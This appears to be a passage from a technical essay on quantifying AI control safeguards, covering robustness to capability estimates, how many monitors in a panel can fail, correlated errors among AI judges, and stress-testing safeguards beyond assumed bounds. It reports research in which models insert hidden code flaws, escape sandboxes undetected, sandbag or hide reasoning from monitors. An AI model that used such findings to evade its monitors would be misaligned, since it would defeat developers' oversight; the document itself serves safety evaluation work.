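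The simplest version of the theorem in Ben-Haim's working paper assumes one unknown quantity and a loss that changes in only one direction as that quantity increases. It also requires that neither the nested sets nor the probabilities depend on the decision, and that both options have some robustness. The paper describes the link between robustness and probability of success as a strict equivalence, which is slightly too strong. For example, if there is no chance that the new site yields between 0.83 and 0.89, the animal's two plans are equally likely to succeed even though one is more robust. The 2008 version more safely states that the less robust option is no more likely to succeed than the other.

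Ben-Haim acknowledges that robustness doesn't always track probability. He gives a counterexample and says the conditions required for tracking may not hold in practice. It would therefore be useful for a developer to check whether they hold for monitors.

### When one ability matters

They hold for the choice between A and B. The only unknown is the model's capability, which raises the miss rate and does not depend on which monitors the developer buys. At a 10% limit, A succeeds if the capability is at most 2.54, and B succeeds if it is at most 3.07. B therefore succeeds whenever A does, so it is at least as likely to succeed under any probability distribution, including one that puts the true capability far from the estimate.

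Suppose the true capability follows a bell curve around the estimate with a standard deviation of 1.5 generations. A then meets the limit with probability 95% and B with probability 98%. If the standard deviation is 3, the probabilities fall to 80% and 85%. If the model is certain to be either at 0 or at 5, the setups are equally likely to succeed. The ranking never reverses, but the probabilities vary widely, so the developer can't determine how safe a setup is from a robustness of 3.07 alone.

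A bad estimate can't reverse the ranking either. Raising the estimate from 0 to 1 lowers the robustness of both setups by one generation. Raising it to 4 leaves both with no robustness, so they tie on that measure, but B still ranks ahead by failure capability. Failure capability is therefore the better number for ranking setups, because it doesn't depend on the estimate. *Review # 30* (Sniedovich, 2011) makes a similar point about another simple problem, arguing that when a single number ranks the options, adding an estimate and a set of neighborhoods only complicates the analysis. The developer still needs the estimate afterwards to judge whether the top-ranked setup is good enough.

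To illustrate No Man's Land, suppose setup C combines a simple check for clumsy attempts with a second monitor for elaborate ones. Models with a capability between 1 and 1.5 tend to make attempts that fall between the two, and C misses 12% of those. Models at every other level up to 8 get fewer than 5% of their usual attempts past it. Although C seems to fail only in a narrow band, its robustness at a 10% limit is 1, well below that of A and B.

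This would be a good argument against the method for a beam or an aquifer, but a misaligned model can choose its behavior. A model at capability 4 can presumably make the same kind of attempt as a weaker model, and it would have good reason to if it knew about the gap. The miss rate can't fall as capability rises if the adversary plays its best strategy. C's low score is then correct, and the theorem's condition on the loss holds by the nature of the problem. But this works only if testers measure the miss rate against the best strategy at each level of capability, rather than against typical attempts.

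The condition that the probabilities don't depend on the decision is easier to violate. Suppose the developer trusts setup B enough to give the agent an extra tool, which makes the agent as capable as the next generation would be. B then tolerates an error of only 2.07 in the original estimate, less than A's 2.54. The developer has to compare the setups with the same model, tools and permissions, or adjust the estimate for each setup.

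A higher chance of staying under the limit also doesn't guarantee less harm on average. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the estimate is exactly right and a 5% chance that the model is 3 generations ahead of it. B is certain to stay below the 10% limit, while A has a 5% chance of exceeding it. Yet A's average miss rate is lower, at 1.1% against 1.5%, because A misses much less when the estimate is right. A developer should prefer B only if staying under 10% matters most, for example because a later safeguard can't handle a higher miss rate.

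### When two abilities matter

Covert capability has several components, and a model could exceed its estimate by more in one, such as secret keeping, than in another, such as opaque reasoning. To illustrate this, we can give the two setups new figures, which are also invented. With A, the requirement holds as long as the model is no more than 2 units above its estimate in either ability. B depends heavily on reading the model's reasoning, so it tolerates an error of only 1 unit in opaque reasoning, but 10 units in secret keeping.

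To apply the formula, the developer has to decide how the sets *U*(*h*) grow in each direction. If both errors may be up to *h*, A's robustness is 2 and B's is 1, the smaller of its two limits. Now suppose *U*(*h*) allows errors of up to *h* in opaque reasoning and 5*h* in secret keeping. A fails once 5*h* exceeds 2, so its robustness falls to 0.4. B's robustness is still 1, because the error in secret keeping at that point is 5, well within its limit.

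| Possible error in secret keeping, relative to opaque reasoning | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 1 | 1 |
| Five times as large | 0.4 | 1 |

The monitors are the same in every row, so the ranking reverses only because the developer's assumption about its own errors changes. Even treating the two errors as equal is a substantive assumption, because it depends on the units. If the developer had scored secret keeping in units five times as large, A would tolerate errors of 2 and 0.4, B would tolerate 1 and 2, and treating the errors as equal would favor B.

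Failure capability is now a boundary instead of a single number, so which setup is more likely to succeed also depends on how probable each combination of capabilities is. Setup A can handle a model that is 1.5 units ahead in opaque reasoning and as expected in secret keeping, but setup B can't. B can handle a model that is as expected in opaque reasoning and 5 units ahead in secret keeping, which A can't.

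Suppose the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 unit for opaque reasoning. If the standard deviation for secret keeping is also 1, A succeeds with probability 96% and B with probability 84%. If it is 5, the probabilities are 64% and 82%. In both cases, the more robust setup is also more likely to succeed, provided that the sets grow in the same proportions as the real errors. But if the standard deviation for secret keeping is 1.9, A is slightly more robust (1.05 against 1), while B is slightly more likely to succeed (84.1% against 83.4%).

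Ben-Haim's formulas can include this information. The sets in *Info-Gap Economics* have a separate scale factor for each uncertain quantity, and his 2001 paper on investment bases the scales on data about how much each asset tends to vary. He also recognizes that the wrong scales can break the link between robustness and probability. In his account, people can learn the right scales through experience, because those who have them succeed more often. This is hard to apply to AI control, because a developer may never find out about an attempt that its monitors missed, and catastrophes do too much harm for it to learn from many of them.

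Ben-Haim also suggests getting around the problem by combining several unknowns into one. The developer could treat the miss rate as the single unknown. But A and B respond differently to the two abilities, so the possible miss rates and their probabilities would depend on which setup the developer chose, and the simple theorem would no longer apply. Ben-Haim has a more general theorem for such cases. It requires the nested sets to agree with the unknown probabilities in a particular way, which he calls coherence, and a developer would have trouble checking that without knowing something about the probabilities.

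The developer can most practically set the scales from its own record. If its past estimates of opaque reasoning turned out to be up to 1 unit too low, and its estimates of secret keeping up to 4 units too low, a ratio of 4 is a sensible starting point. The record will usually be short, and some errors may never have been discovered. But to choose between these two setups, the developer only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 2, because under the robustness formula A is better below 2 and B is better above it.

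## Finding how many safeguards may fail

The robustness curve of info-gap theory measures how much error in one estimate is tolerable. Safeguards can also fail completely, one at a time. A monitor might crash, read the wrong log, or miss one kind of action. A developer with several monitors needs to know how many can fail before the whole system gives the wrong result. Statisticians have studied the same question about data points since the 1960s, and they call the answer the breakdown point.

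### The mean and the median

Nine people measure a table and all get about 150 cm, but one of them types 15,000 by mistake. The mean jumps to 1,800 cm, while the median, the middle value, stays near 150. One large enough typing error can move the mean arbitrarily far, but it would take five bad entries out of nine to move the median as far.

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber popularized a version for finite samples in 1983. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, state it roughly as follows. Take a sample of *n* values and replace any *k* of them with anything at all. The breakdown point of an estimator is

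(1/*n*) × the smallest *k* for which the replacements can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

This gives 1/*n* for the mean. For the median it gives (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by *n*, which is 5/9 for nine values and close to one half for large samples.

Other authors, including Loh (2023) in *Robust statistics*, define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad values that an estimator survives. The mean then has a breakdown point of 0, and the median of nine values has 4/9. The two conventions always differ by one observation. That hardly matters for a thousand readings, but it does for nine monitors, so a safety case should state whether "four" is the number of failures the panel survives or the number that defeats it.

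### The damage before breakdown

An estimate can go badly wrong without moving arbitrarily far. To study this, Huber proposed a contamination model in 1964:

*F* = (1 − *ε*)*F*₀ + *εH*.

Here *F*₀ is the distribution of the good data, *ε* is the share of bad data, and *H* is the distribution of the bad data, which may be anything. The maximum-bias curve shows the largest error that any *H* can cause at each value of *ε*.

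Loh derives this curve for the median when the good data follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The worst *H* puts all the bad values far out on one side, say the right. None of them then lies below the median *b*, so the good values must supply the whole lower half of the data. If Φ(*b*) is the share of the bell curve below *b*, this means that (1 − *ε*)Φ(*b*) = 1/2, and therefore

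*b* = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − *ε*))).

| Share of bad data | Worst error of the median (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 45% | 1.34 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% | unbounded |

This is a robustness curve with its axes swapped. For a largest acceptable error *r*, the median tolerates a share of bad data of

*ε̂* = 1 − 1/(2Φ(*r*)),

which is 28% for half a standard deviation and 41% for a whole one. The breakdown point, 50%, is where the maximum-bias curve becomes vertical. For the mean the curve is vertical from the start, because any share of bad data can cause an unlimited error.

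Someone who needs an estimate within half a standard deviation therefore has to keep bad data below 28%, a limit that can't be read from a breakdown point of 50%. The breakdown point also doesn't help much in choosing between good estimators, since Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, found a breakdown point of 50% for a whole family of them. Huber once compared the breakdown point to the size of the disturbance that brings down a bridge, but a much smaller disturbance may make a bridge unsafe to drive on.

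Experience with small failures is also a poor guide to larger ones. When there is very little bad data, each additional percentage point of bad data raises the median's worst error by about 0.0125 standard deviations. Extrapolating at that rate gives an error of 0.31 at 25% bad data and 0.50 at 40%, but the true figures are 0.43 and 0.97. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the rule of thumb that such extrapolations are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable a little beyond half of it.

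### Nine monitors and a threshold

Suppose nine monitors review each of an agent's actions, and an alarm sounds whenever at least three of them flag it. If an action is so plainly harmful that all nine would flag it, seven monitors have to fail to silence the alarm, because that leaves only two flags. Three faulty monitors are enough to force a false alarm about an action that none of them would otherwise flag.

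If an alarm goes off when at least *k* of *n* monitors flag, silencing it takes *n* − *k* + 1 failures and forcing it takes *k*. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1.

| Flags needed for an alarm | Failures that silence a justified alarm | Failures that force a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

With nine monitors, a developer who wants more protection against one kind of error must give up the same amount against the other. Tolerating one more error of each kind takes two more monitors and a threshold one flag higher.

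The same trade-off arises in statistics. If each monitor gives a suspicion score, requiring three flags is the same as checking whether the third-highest score exceeds a limit. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove that the *j*th-smallest of *n* values tolerates *j* − 1 or *n* − *j* bad ones, whichever is less. The third-highest of nine scores is the seventh-smallest, so it tolerates two. The middle score tolerates four, the most possible, and using it amounts to a majority vote. A developer may still prefer a threshold of three, because missed sabotage usually does more harm than a false alarm.

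The figure of seven applies to an action that all nine monitors would flag. If only four would flag it, two failures are enough to prevent the alarm, and if only three would, one is enough. Breakdown points in statistics can depend on the data in the same way. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) discusses the median distance from the median, a common measure of spread. In a sample of eleven different values, it takes five bad ones to break this measure. But if five of the eleven values are identical, changing one other value to match them reduces the measured spread to zero. A developer should therefore work out the number for the least obvious harmful action that the guarantee covers.

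### Facing a stronger model

It takes seven failures to silence the panel however capable the agent is, but a more capable agent makes seven failures more likely. Let *p* be the probability that a harmful action gets past any one monitor. If the monitors' errors are independent, the panel misses the action with probability

36*p*⁷(1 − *p*)² + 9*p*⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*⁹,

where the three terms cover exactly seven, eight and nine failures. If all nine monitors share one weakness, they fail together and the panel is no better than a single monitor.

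| Miss rate of each monitor | Panel's miss rate, independent errors | Panel's miss rate, one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 30% |
| 50% | 9% | 50% |
| 70% | 46% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

The independent panel's miss rate rises more than a hundredfold between the second row and the fourth. In the last row, the panel does worse than one monitor because it still needs three flags. If the developer can accept a panel miss rate of 10%, each monitor may miss about 51% of harmful actions when errors are independent, but only 10% when the monitors share the weakness.

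Even a small shared weakness can cause most of the panel's misses. Suppose each of the nine monitors still misses 30% of harmful actions, but 1% of harmful actions get past all nine because of a shared weakness, and the monitors' other misses are independent. The panel then misses 1.4% of harmful actions, three times as many as if all misses were independent. If the shared weakness covers 10% of harmful actions, the panel misses 10.1%.

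Doubt about the model's capability has a similar effect. If a developer thinks the agent is equally likely to get past each monitor 30% or 70% of the time, the panel's miss rate is 23%, the average of 0.4% and 46%. Using the average rate of 50% for each monitor would give only 9%, as the table shows. That figure is too low because an agent that is stronger than expected raises the miss rates of all nine monitors together.

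Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list seven general ways in which alignment techniques can fail. One is extreme or sudden growth in capability, since some techniques may work only up to a certain level. They also give an example of how correlation between failures affects risk. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when the failures are independent, and once in ten when they are perfectly correlated. Knowing how many safeguards can fail safely therefore helps a developer only to the extent that the failures are independent.

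### How separate AI models' errors are

Many monitors are themselves AI models, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel that matches the example above. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, measured against the majority view of 100 human annotators.

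If the models erred independently at that rate, seven or more would be wrong together on 0.7% of the pairs. Kohli's counts imply that at least seven gave the *same* wrong answer on 12.3%. All nine were wrong on 5.1%.

Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of independent votes,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between two models' errors. With *φ* = 0.39, nine models are worth 2.2 votes. However many models of this kind one adds, the number can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

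Some of the overlap comes from ambiguous sentences, since 36 of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong were in the third that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of it, because the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli also estimates that human panels provide roughly twice as many effective votes as the models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

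Monitors from different companies may still fail together. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a small exploratory comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models got 6 of 46 science questions wrong, and that their shared wrong answers tended to be confident.

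Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a drop in correlation may achieve little. If two monitors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful actions and their errors have correlation *ρ*, they both miss a share of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

How often two monitors both fail depends on each one's error rate as well as on their correlation. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using probes that read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

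By the same formula, a weaker monitor can be the better addition. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, leaves 5.5% that both miss. Adding a weaker monitor that misses 30%, but independently of the first, leaves 3%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that research should often favor techniques that fail separately over more reliable ones that fail together.

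Better models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more closely matching errors, even across different companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. A developer who upgrades all nine monitors may lower the miss rate of each while making them more likely to fail together.

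Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. This is a concern when a monitor comes from the same model family as the agent it monitors.

Correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine how often all the monitors in a panel fail together. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all harmful actions, and any two both miss a quarter, so each pair looks independent. If all three are independent, an eighth of the actions get past all of them. But that share would be a quarter if every action got past either all three monitors or exactly one, with the four possibilities equally likely. It would be zero if every action got past either none or exactly two, again with the four possibilities equally likely. Both cases give the same figures for each monitor and each pair as full independence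 does.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proved this point in general and measured its effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted a little over 2%. The count is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the low end is above the prediction. A developer should therefore count how often the whole panel misses a red team's attempts, instead of calculating that rate from the individual monitors. By the formula for runs of failures, 300 independent attempts with no panel misses would support an upper limit of 1% on the panel's miss rate.

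Lowering the number of flags needed to raise an alarm can recover some of the lost protection. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models disagree on a question, nobody knows which dissenter to believe, but a developer can act on a single flag from a monitor. If errors on harmful actions overlapped as they did in Kohli's panel, lowering the threshold from three flags to one would cut the panel's misses from at least 12.3% to 5.1%. However, any one faulty monitor could then cause a false alarm.

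Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give two models a claim and its opposite in separate queries. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. In their illustration, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false statement, so it gives only a lower limit on the number of shared errors. A developer could apply it to monitors by asking in one query whether an action is safe and in another whether it is harmful.

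These measurements don't transfer directly to AI control. In all of them the models answered ordinary questions and nobody was trying to fool them, whereas a misaligned model could look for actions that most monitors miss. But the models in these studies also saw the same text, and monitors that see different things, such as the code an agent writes and the network traffic it causes, may well fail together less often.

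### What counts as breaking down

Davies and Gather argue that breakdown points are useful for comparing procedures only when the problem has a suitable symmetry. For the median, the symmetry is that adding 10 to every value should add 10 to the estimate. This is what makes one half the highest breakdown point possible. Take the sample

1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 1,000,001.3, 1,000,001.5, 1,000,001.8.

Suppose a sample of six has three low values and three that are about a million higher. All six could have been low before someone moved three up, or all six could have been high before someone moved three down. An estimator robust to three bad values out of six would have to give a result near the low values in the first case and near the high values in the second. It can't do both, because the sample is the same in each case.

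Without such a symmetry, any estimator can be given a perfect breakdown point of 1 by cutting off its results at −*n* and *n*. Bad data can then never move it arbitrarily far, though a single bad value may still push it all the way to *n*. Davies and Gather knew of no problem without such a symmetry where anyone could prove that reasonable procedures must have a breakdown point below 1. They considered the connection between symmetry and breakdown fragile even for the median, because if one of the six values above were slightly different, the argument from symmetry would no longer apply, but the median would still break down.

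In one of several responses the journal printed, Hampel pointed out that symmetry was never part of the original definition and that the breakdown point should be a flexible tool adapted to each problem. In another, Genton and Lucas (2005) proposed that an estimator has broken down when it no longer conveys useful information about the good data. They had in mind cases such as a time series where one huge outlier drives the estimate to zero, which is the middle of its range.

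Davies and Gather answered in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that an uninformative estimate need not be a disaster. German insurers have to use life expectancies set by law. A fixed figure of 75 years for men would ignore all the data and noticeably affect the companies, but it would not ruin them. A fixed figure of 65 would, because it is much further from actual lifespans. In their view, the size of the error is what matters, and whether a definition of breakdown is sensible can be judged only case by case.

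He (2005), in another response under that title, recommended following the spirit of the concept rather than the letter, and suggested, for instance, that one could reasonably say a classification rule has broken down when it does no better than a random guess.

The definition of a breakdown point has to change with the problem, as a monitoring panel shows. The panel outputs either an alarm or no alarm, so its output can't move arbitrarily far, and its breakdown point under the textbook definition is always 1. The only obvious symmetry is between the two outputs, and a rule that treated them alike would be a majority vote. A developer who fears sabotage more than false alarms has no reason to choose that rule.

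For monitoring, breakdown therefore has to mean a wrong decision. The counts of seven and three already use this definition, and a panel needs both because its two errors have different consequences. A panel that always raises the alarm stops the agent's work, and one that never does lets sabotage through, although both are equally uninformative. He's standard of a random guess would also be too low. A panel that misses 46% of harmful actions and seldom raises a false alarm is much better than guessing, but it fails a requirement to miss no more than 10%.

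The outcome may also depend on a decision made after the alarm. According to another of the responses, a robust estimate at one stage of an analysis doesn't make the final result robust. Seven monitors have to fail before the panel misses a plainly harmful action, but if all its alarms go to one on-call engineer, a single overlooked message has the same effect.

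## Testing beyond the assumed bound

The miss rates for setups A and B at capabilities 2, 3 and 4 came from a formula. Real monitors have no such formula, so testers have to test the safeguards against adversaries stronger than the bound allows. In 2011, the operators of nuclear power plants in the European Union had to do something similar on paper.

### The stress tests after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The tsunami was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. Two weeks later, the European Council called for a safety review of all EU nuclear plants. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, describes the resulting stress tests as targeted reassessments of safety margins.

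A nuclear plant's design basis includes the strongest earthquake and the highest flood it must withstand, just as the design basis threat describes the attackers its guards must defeat. The stress tests examined what would happen if an earthquake or flood exceeded those levels. FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), the Belgian regulator's version of the European rules, required operators to estimate how severe an earthquake would have to be before the plant lost its basic safety functions or severe fuel damage became unavoidable.

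Operators also had to assume that the plant's protections failed one after another, however unlikely. For a power failure, they assumed the loss of first the grid, then the ordinary backup generators, and then any other backup source. They had to state how long the plant could last before fuel damage became unavoidable, assuming no heavy deliveries could reach the site for 72 hours.

The operators' reports had to identify cliff-edge effects, where a small step beyond the assumed conditions makes the outcome much worse. One of FANC's examples is a flood at a protective dike, where water just below the top does little harm but a few more centimeters can flood the plant. Another is a battery that runs out during a blackout. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2012)571* (2012) listed four reactors where operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all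 electrical power, the means of removing heat, or both.

The Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia is an example of a margin beyond a design limit. Its engineers designed it in the 1970s for a peak ground acceleration of 0.30 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), according to *A review of the seismotectonics and some considerations on the seismic hazard* (Sirovich, Suhadolc and colleagues, 2014). Slovenian analysts considered core damage likely at around 0.8 g or more, about 2.7 times the design level. This margin doesn't measure how likely such an earthquake is, and the original designers had no probabilistic study of the local hazard.

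According to the French regulator ASN, the operator EDF studied an earthquake 1.5 times as strong as the one assumed in the design and found no failure of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The margin is therefore at least 1.5, but the study doesn't show at what strength the containment would fail, which could be 1.6 or 3 times the design earthquake.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that only a few countries measured their plants' robustness all the way to the cliff edge. ENSREG (2012) found that national approaches differed significantly and that assessors had difficulty with margins beyond the design basis, so it recommended common guidance. Belgian operators also had little time, with less than four months from the latest starting date to the final report, and FANC let them use engineering judgment where studies were not ready.

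A study published by Greens/EFA (2011), a group in the European Parliament, also criticized the tests' specifications for having no criteria for "robustness", ignoring the aging of materials, and relying on safety cases that were often out of date. An AI developer could repeat the last mistake by testing a system far beyond the assumed bound while relying on an outdated description of it.

### The procedure for an AI system

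Adapted to AI control, the steps are:

1. Describe the safeguards as they stand on a stated date, in the least favorable state that the rules allow, for instance with the agent's widest permissions and the fewest reviewers on duty.
2. Check that they meet the requirement at the assumed bound.
3. Raise the adversary's capability in steps, whether or not such an adversary seems likely.
4. At each step, switch off the safeguards one after another, and switch off together any that could fail from the same cause.
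5. Record where the requirement fails, which safeguard fails first, how suddenly, and how long staff would have to respond.
6. Propose changes that would remove a cliff edge or move it further away.
7. Have outsiders review the result.

The capability recorded in step 5 is the failure capability. Step 7 is worth doing even when the operator is competent. For example, ONR's *National Final Report on European Council "Stress Tests"* (2011), which covered the UK plants, included findings by the regulator that the operators had not identified.

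Some cliff edges in AI control have little to do with how clever the agent is. The eleven reviewers in the earlier example each clear an alarm every five minutes, so they can handle 1,056 alarms in an eight-hour day. They receive 1,047. If the agent takes on 5% more work, they receive about 1,099 and fall 43 alarms further behind every day. After a month, a new alarm waits more than a day for review, by which time it may be too late to stop anything.

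Step 3 is much harder for AI than for earthquakes. An engineer can calculate the force a 0.8 g earthquake would exert on a wall without having experienced one, but nobody can calculate what a model two generations ahead would try.

### Standing in for a stronger model

The most direct substitute is a real model stronger than the one in use. A developer might test the monitors meant for its current model by having an unreleased successor try to evade them. This produces attempts that the testers might never have thought of. However, the developer has no stronger model to use when testing safeguards for its strongest one, which may be the one that most needs testing. A generally more capable model may also be no better at hiding, and it may refuse to play the adversary or deliberately hold back. If testers count refusals as successes for the safeguards, the results will look reassuring even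 though a refusal doesn't test the safeguards.

Another approach is to give the red team more time, more attempts or more information about the safeguards than the model would have. Extra attempts imitate a more persistent adversary, but not one with better ideas. People who know the monitors well can supply some of those ideas, but they read and write code far more slowly than a model. The test therefore overestimates the risk if the real model would get only one try, and underestimates it if a future model would find a plan that none of the testers considered.

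Testers can also weaken the overseer, by using an older or smaller model as the monitor or by withholding some of the information it normally sees. This takes little effort and can be used to test even the developer's best model. But the adversary still behaves like today's model. An old monitor may miss an attempt because it can't follow the code, while a future monitor might follow the code but miss something subtler. Changing the monitor also changes which errors it shares with the agent and with the other monitors, so the test may miss shared errors that exist in the real system.

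None of these methods shows how much progress in capability the imitation represents. Giving a red team two extra weeks might be equivalent to half a generation of progress or to three. A developer can estimate this by comparing an earlier imitation with a later model. Suppose that last year its testers weakened a monitor to imitate one generation of progress and measured a miss rate of 6%. This year's model, one generation later, gets 9% of its attempts past the same monitor at full strength. The imitation was too mild, so the next one should weaken the monitor more. The developer can make this comparison only once per generation, and only if it keeps the old monitor.

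### Oversight across a measured gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used models that really did differ in ability. They had 14 language models, the strongest a version of ChatGPT-4o, play four games in nearly every pairing. In each game, one side (Houdini) tried to defeat oversight and the other (the Guard) tried to prevent this.

| Game | Houdini's role | Guard's role | Effect of greater general ability |
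|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A secret killer among the players | Five villagers who discuss and vote on whom to eliminate | Both sides improve, the Guards faster |
| Debate | Two debaters who defend opposite answers | A judge who reads three rounds of argument | The judge improves, the debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer who adds a hidden flaw to a program | An inspector of the program | Houdini improves much faster |
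| Wargames | An AI trying to escape from a fictional company | The company's monitor | The monitor improves, Houdini hardly does |

In Wargames, a separate model narrated five simulated months and decided whether the AI had escaped. Debate used questions from four datasets, and on one, stronger judges were hardly better than weak ones.

The researchers scored the players with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

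1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A Guard wins 50% of the time when its rating equals Houdini's, and 9.1% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model received separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability *g* along a sloped line between two plateaus:

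- below a level *g*₁, the model can't play the game, and its rating stays at *E*₁;
- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, its rating is *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁);
- above *g*₂, it gains nothing from being smarter, and its rating stays at *E*₂.

The slope *α* is how many points of game skill each point of general ability adds. To check this shape, the researchers used a simple version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by bringing the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16, so nobody can improve on that strategy. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings followed the predicted shape, with some scatter among the weaker models.

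If every adversary in a test falls on the lower plateau, a tester could easily conclude that more capability makes no difference to how well the safeguards work. The first model beyond *g*₁ then does better against the safeguards than any of those results would suggest.

For a model 400 points above its overseer in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Their strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so they calculated these rates by extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither side would reach its upper plateau.

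The estimates also assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Using more steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed, and two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed only 64% of the time. For each game, the researchers chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

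The same gap in general ability produces such different results because the outcome depends on the gap in skill at the particular game. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched at the game, and Houdini then gains 400 points of general ability. If Houdini's slope is 0, the Guard still wins half the time. If the slope is 1, the Guard wins 9.1% of the time, and if it is 2, only 1.0%. Starting positions also matter, since with a slope of 1, a Guard that began 200 points ahead in the game would win 24% of the time instead of 9.1%.

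Debate has the slopes an overseer would want, but its 51.7% is close to the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. In Backdoor Code, the slopes favor Houdini. The 9.4% in Wargames is odder, because stronger models were hardly better at escaping. Presumably the weaker models could already escape fairly easily, at least as the narrator judged it, and a weak Guard could do little to stop them.

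Even in Backdoor Code, stronger models' working flaws were no more likely to fool the Guard. The slope there was steep because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked, so a developer who used it to forecast covert capability would be forecasting programming skill. For a control guarantee, it helps to measure separately how often the adversary produces something harmful and how often the monitors miss it.

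The games are much simpler than real work, and Engels and colleagues prompted the models to act as adversaries rather than training them to. The experiments also ended in April 2025, so the models are old. The estimates at 400 points are therefore a poor guide to current monitors. The method is more useful, because a developer can fit the same two lines to its own agents and monitors and see which is steeper.

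### Whether newer models are harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. By December, AISI had used its tests of unreleased frontier models to track the properties that monitors rely on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

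Some of the figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026). The sandbox in the table is a simulated closed environment that limits what the agent can reach.

| Measurement | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written working, in minutes a strong student would need | About 6 | About 40 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Control over the content of written reasoning, when instructed | Weaker | Stronger, but hard to sustain over very long texts |
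| Attempts that escaped the weakest sandbox without an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (a newer, unnamed model) |

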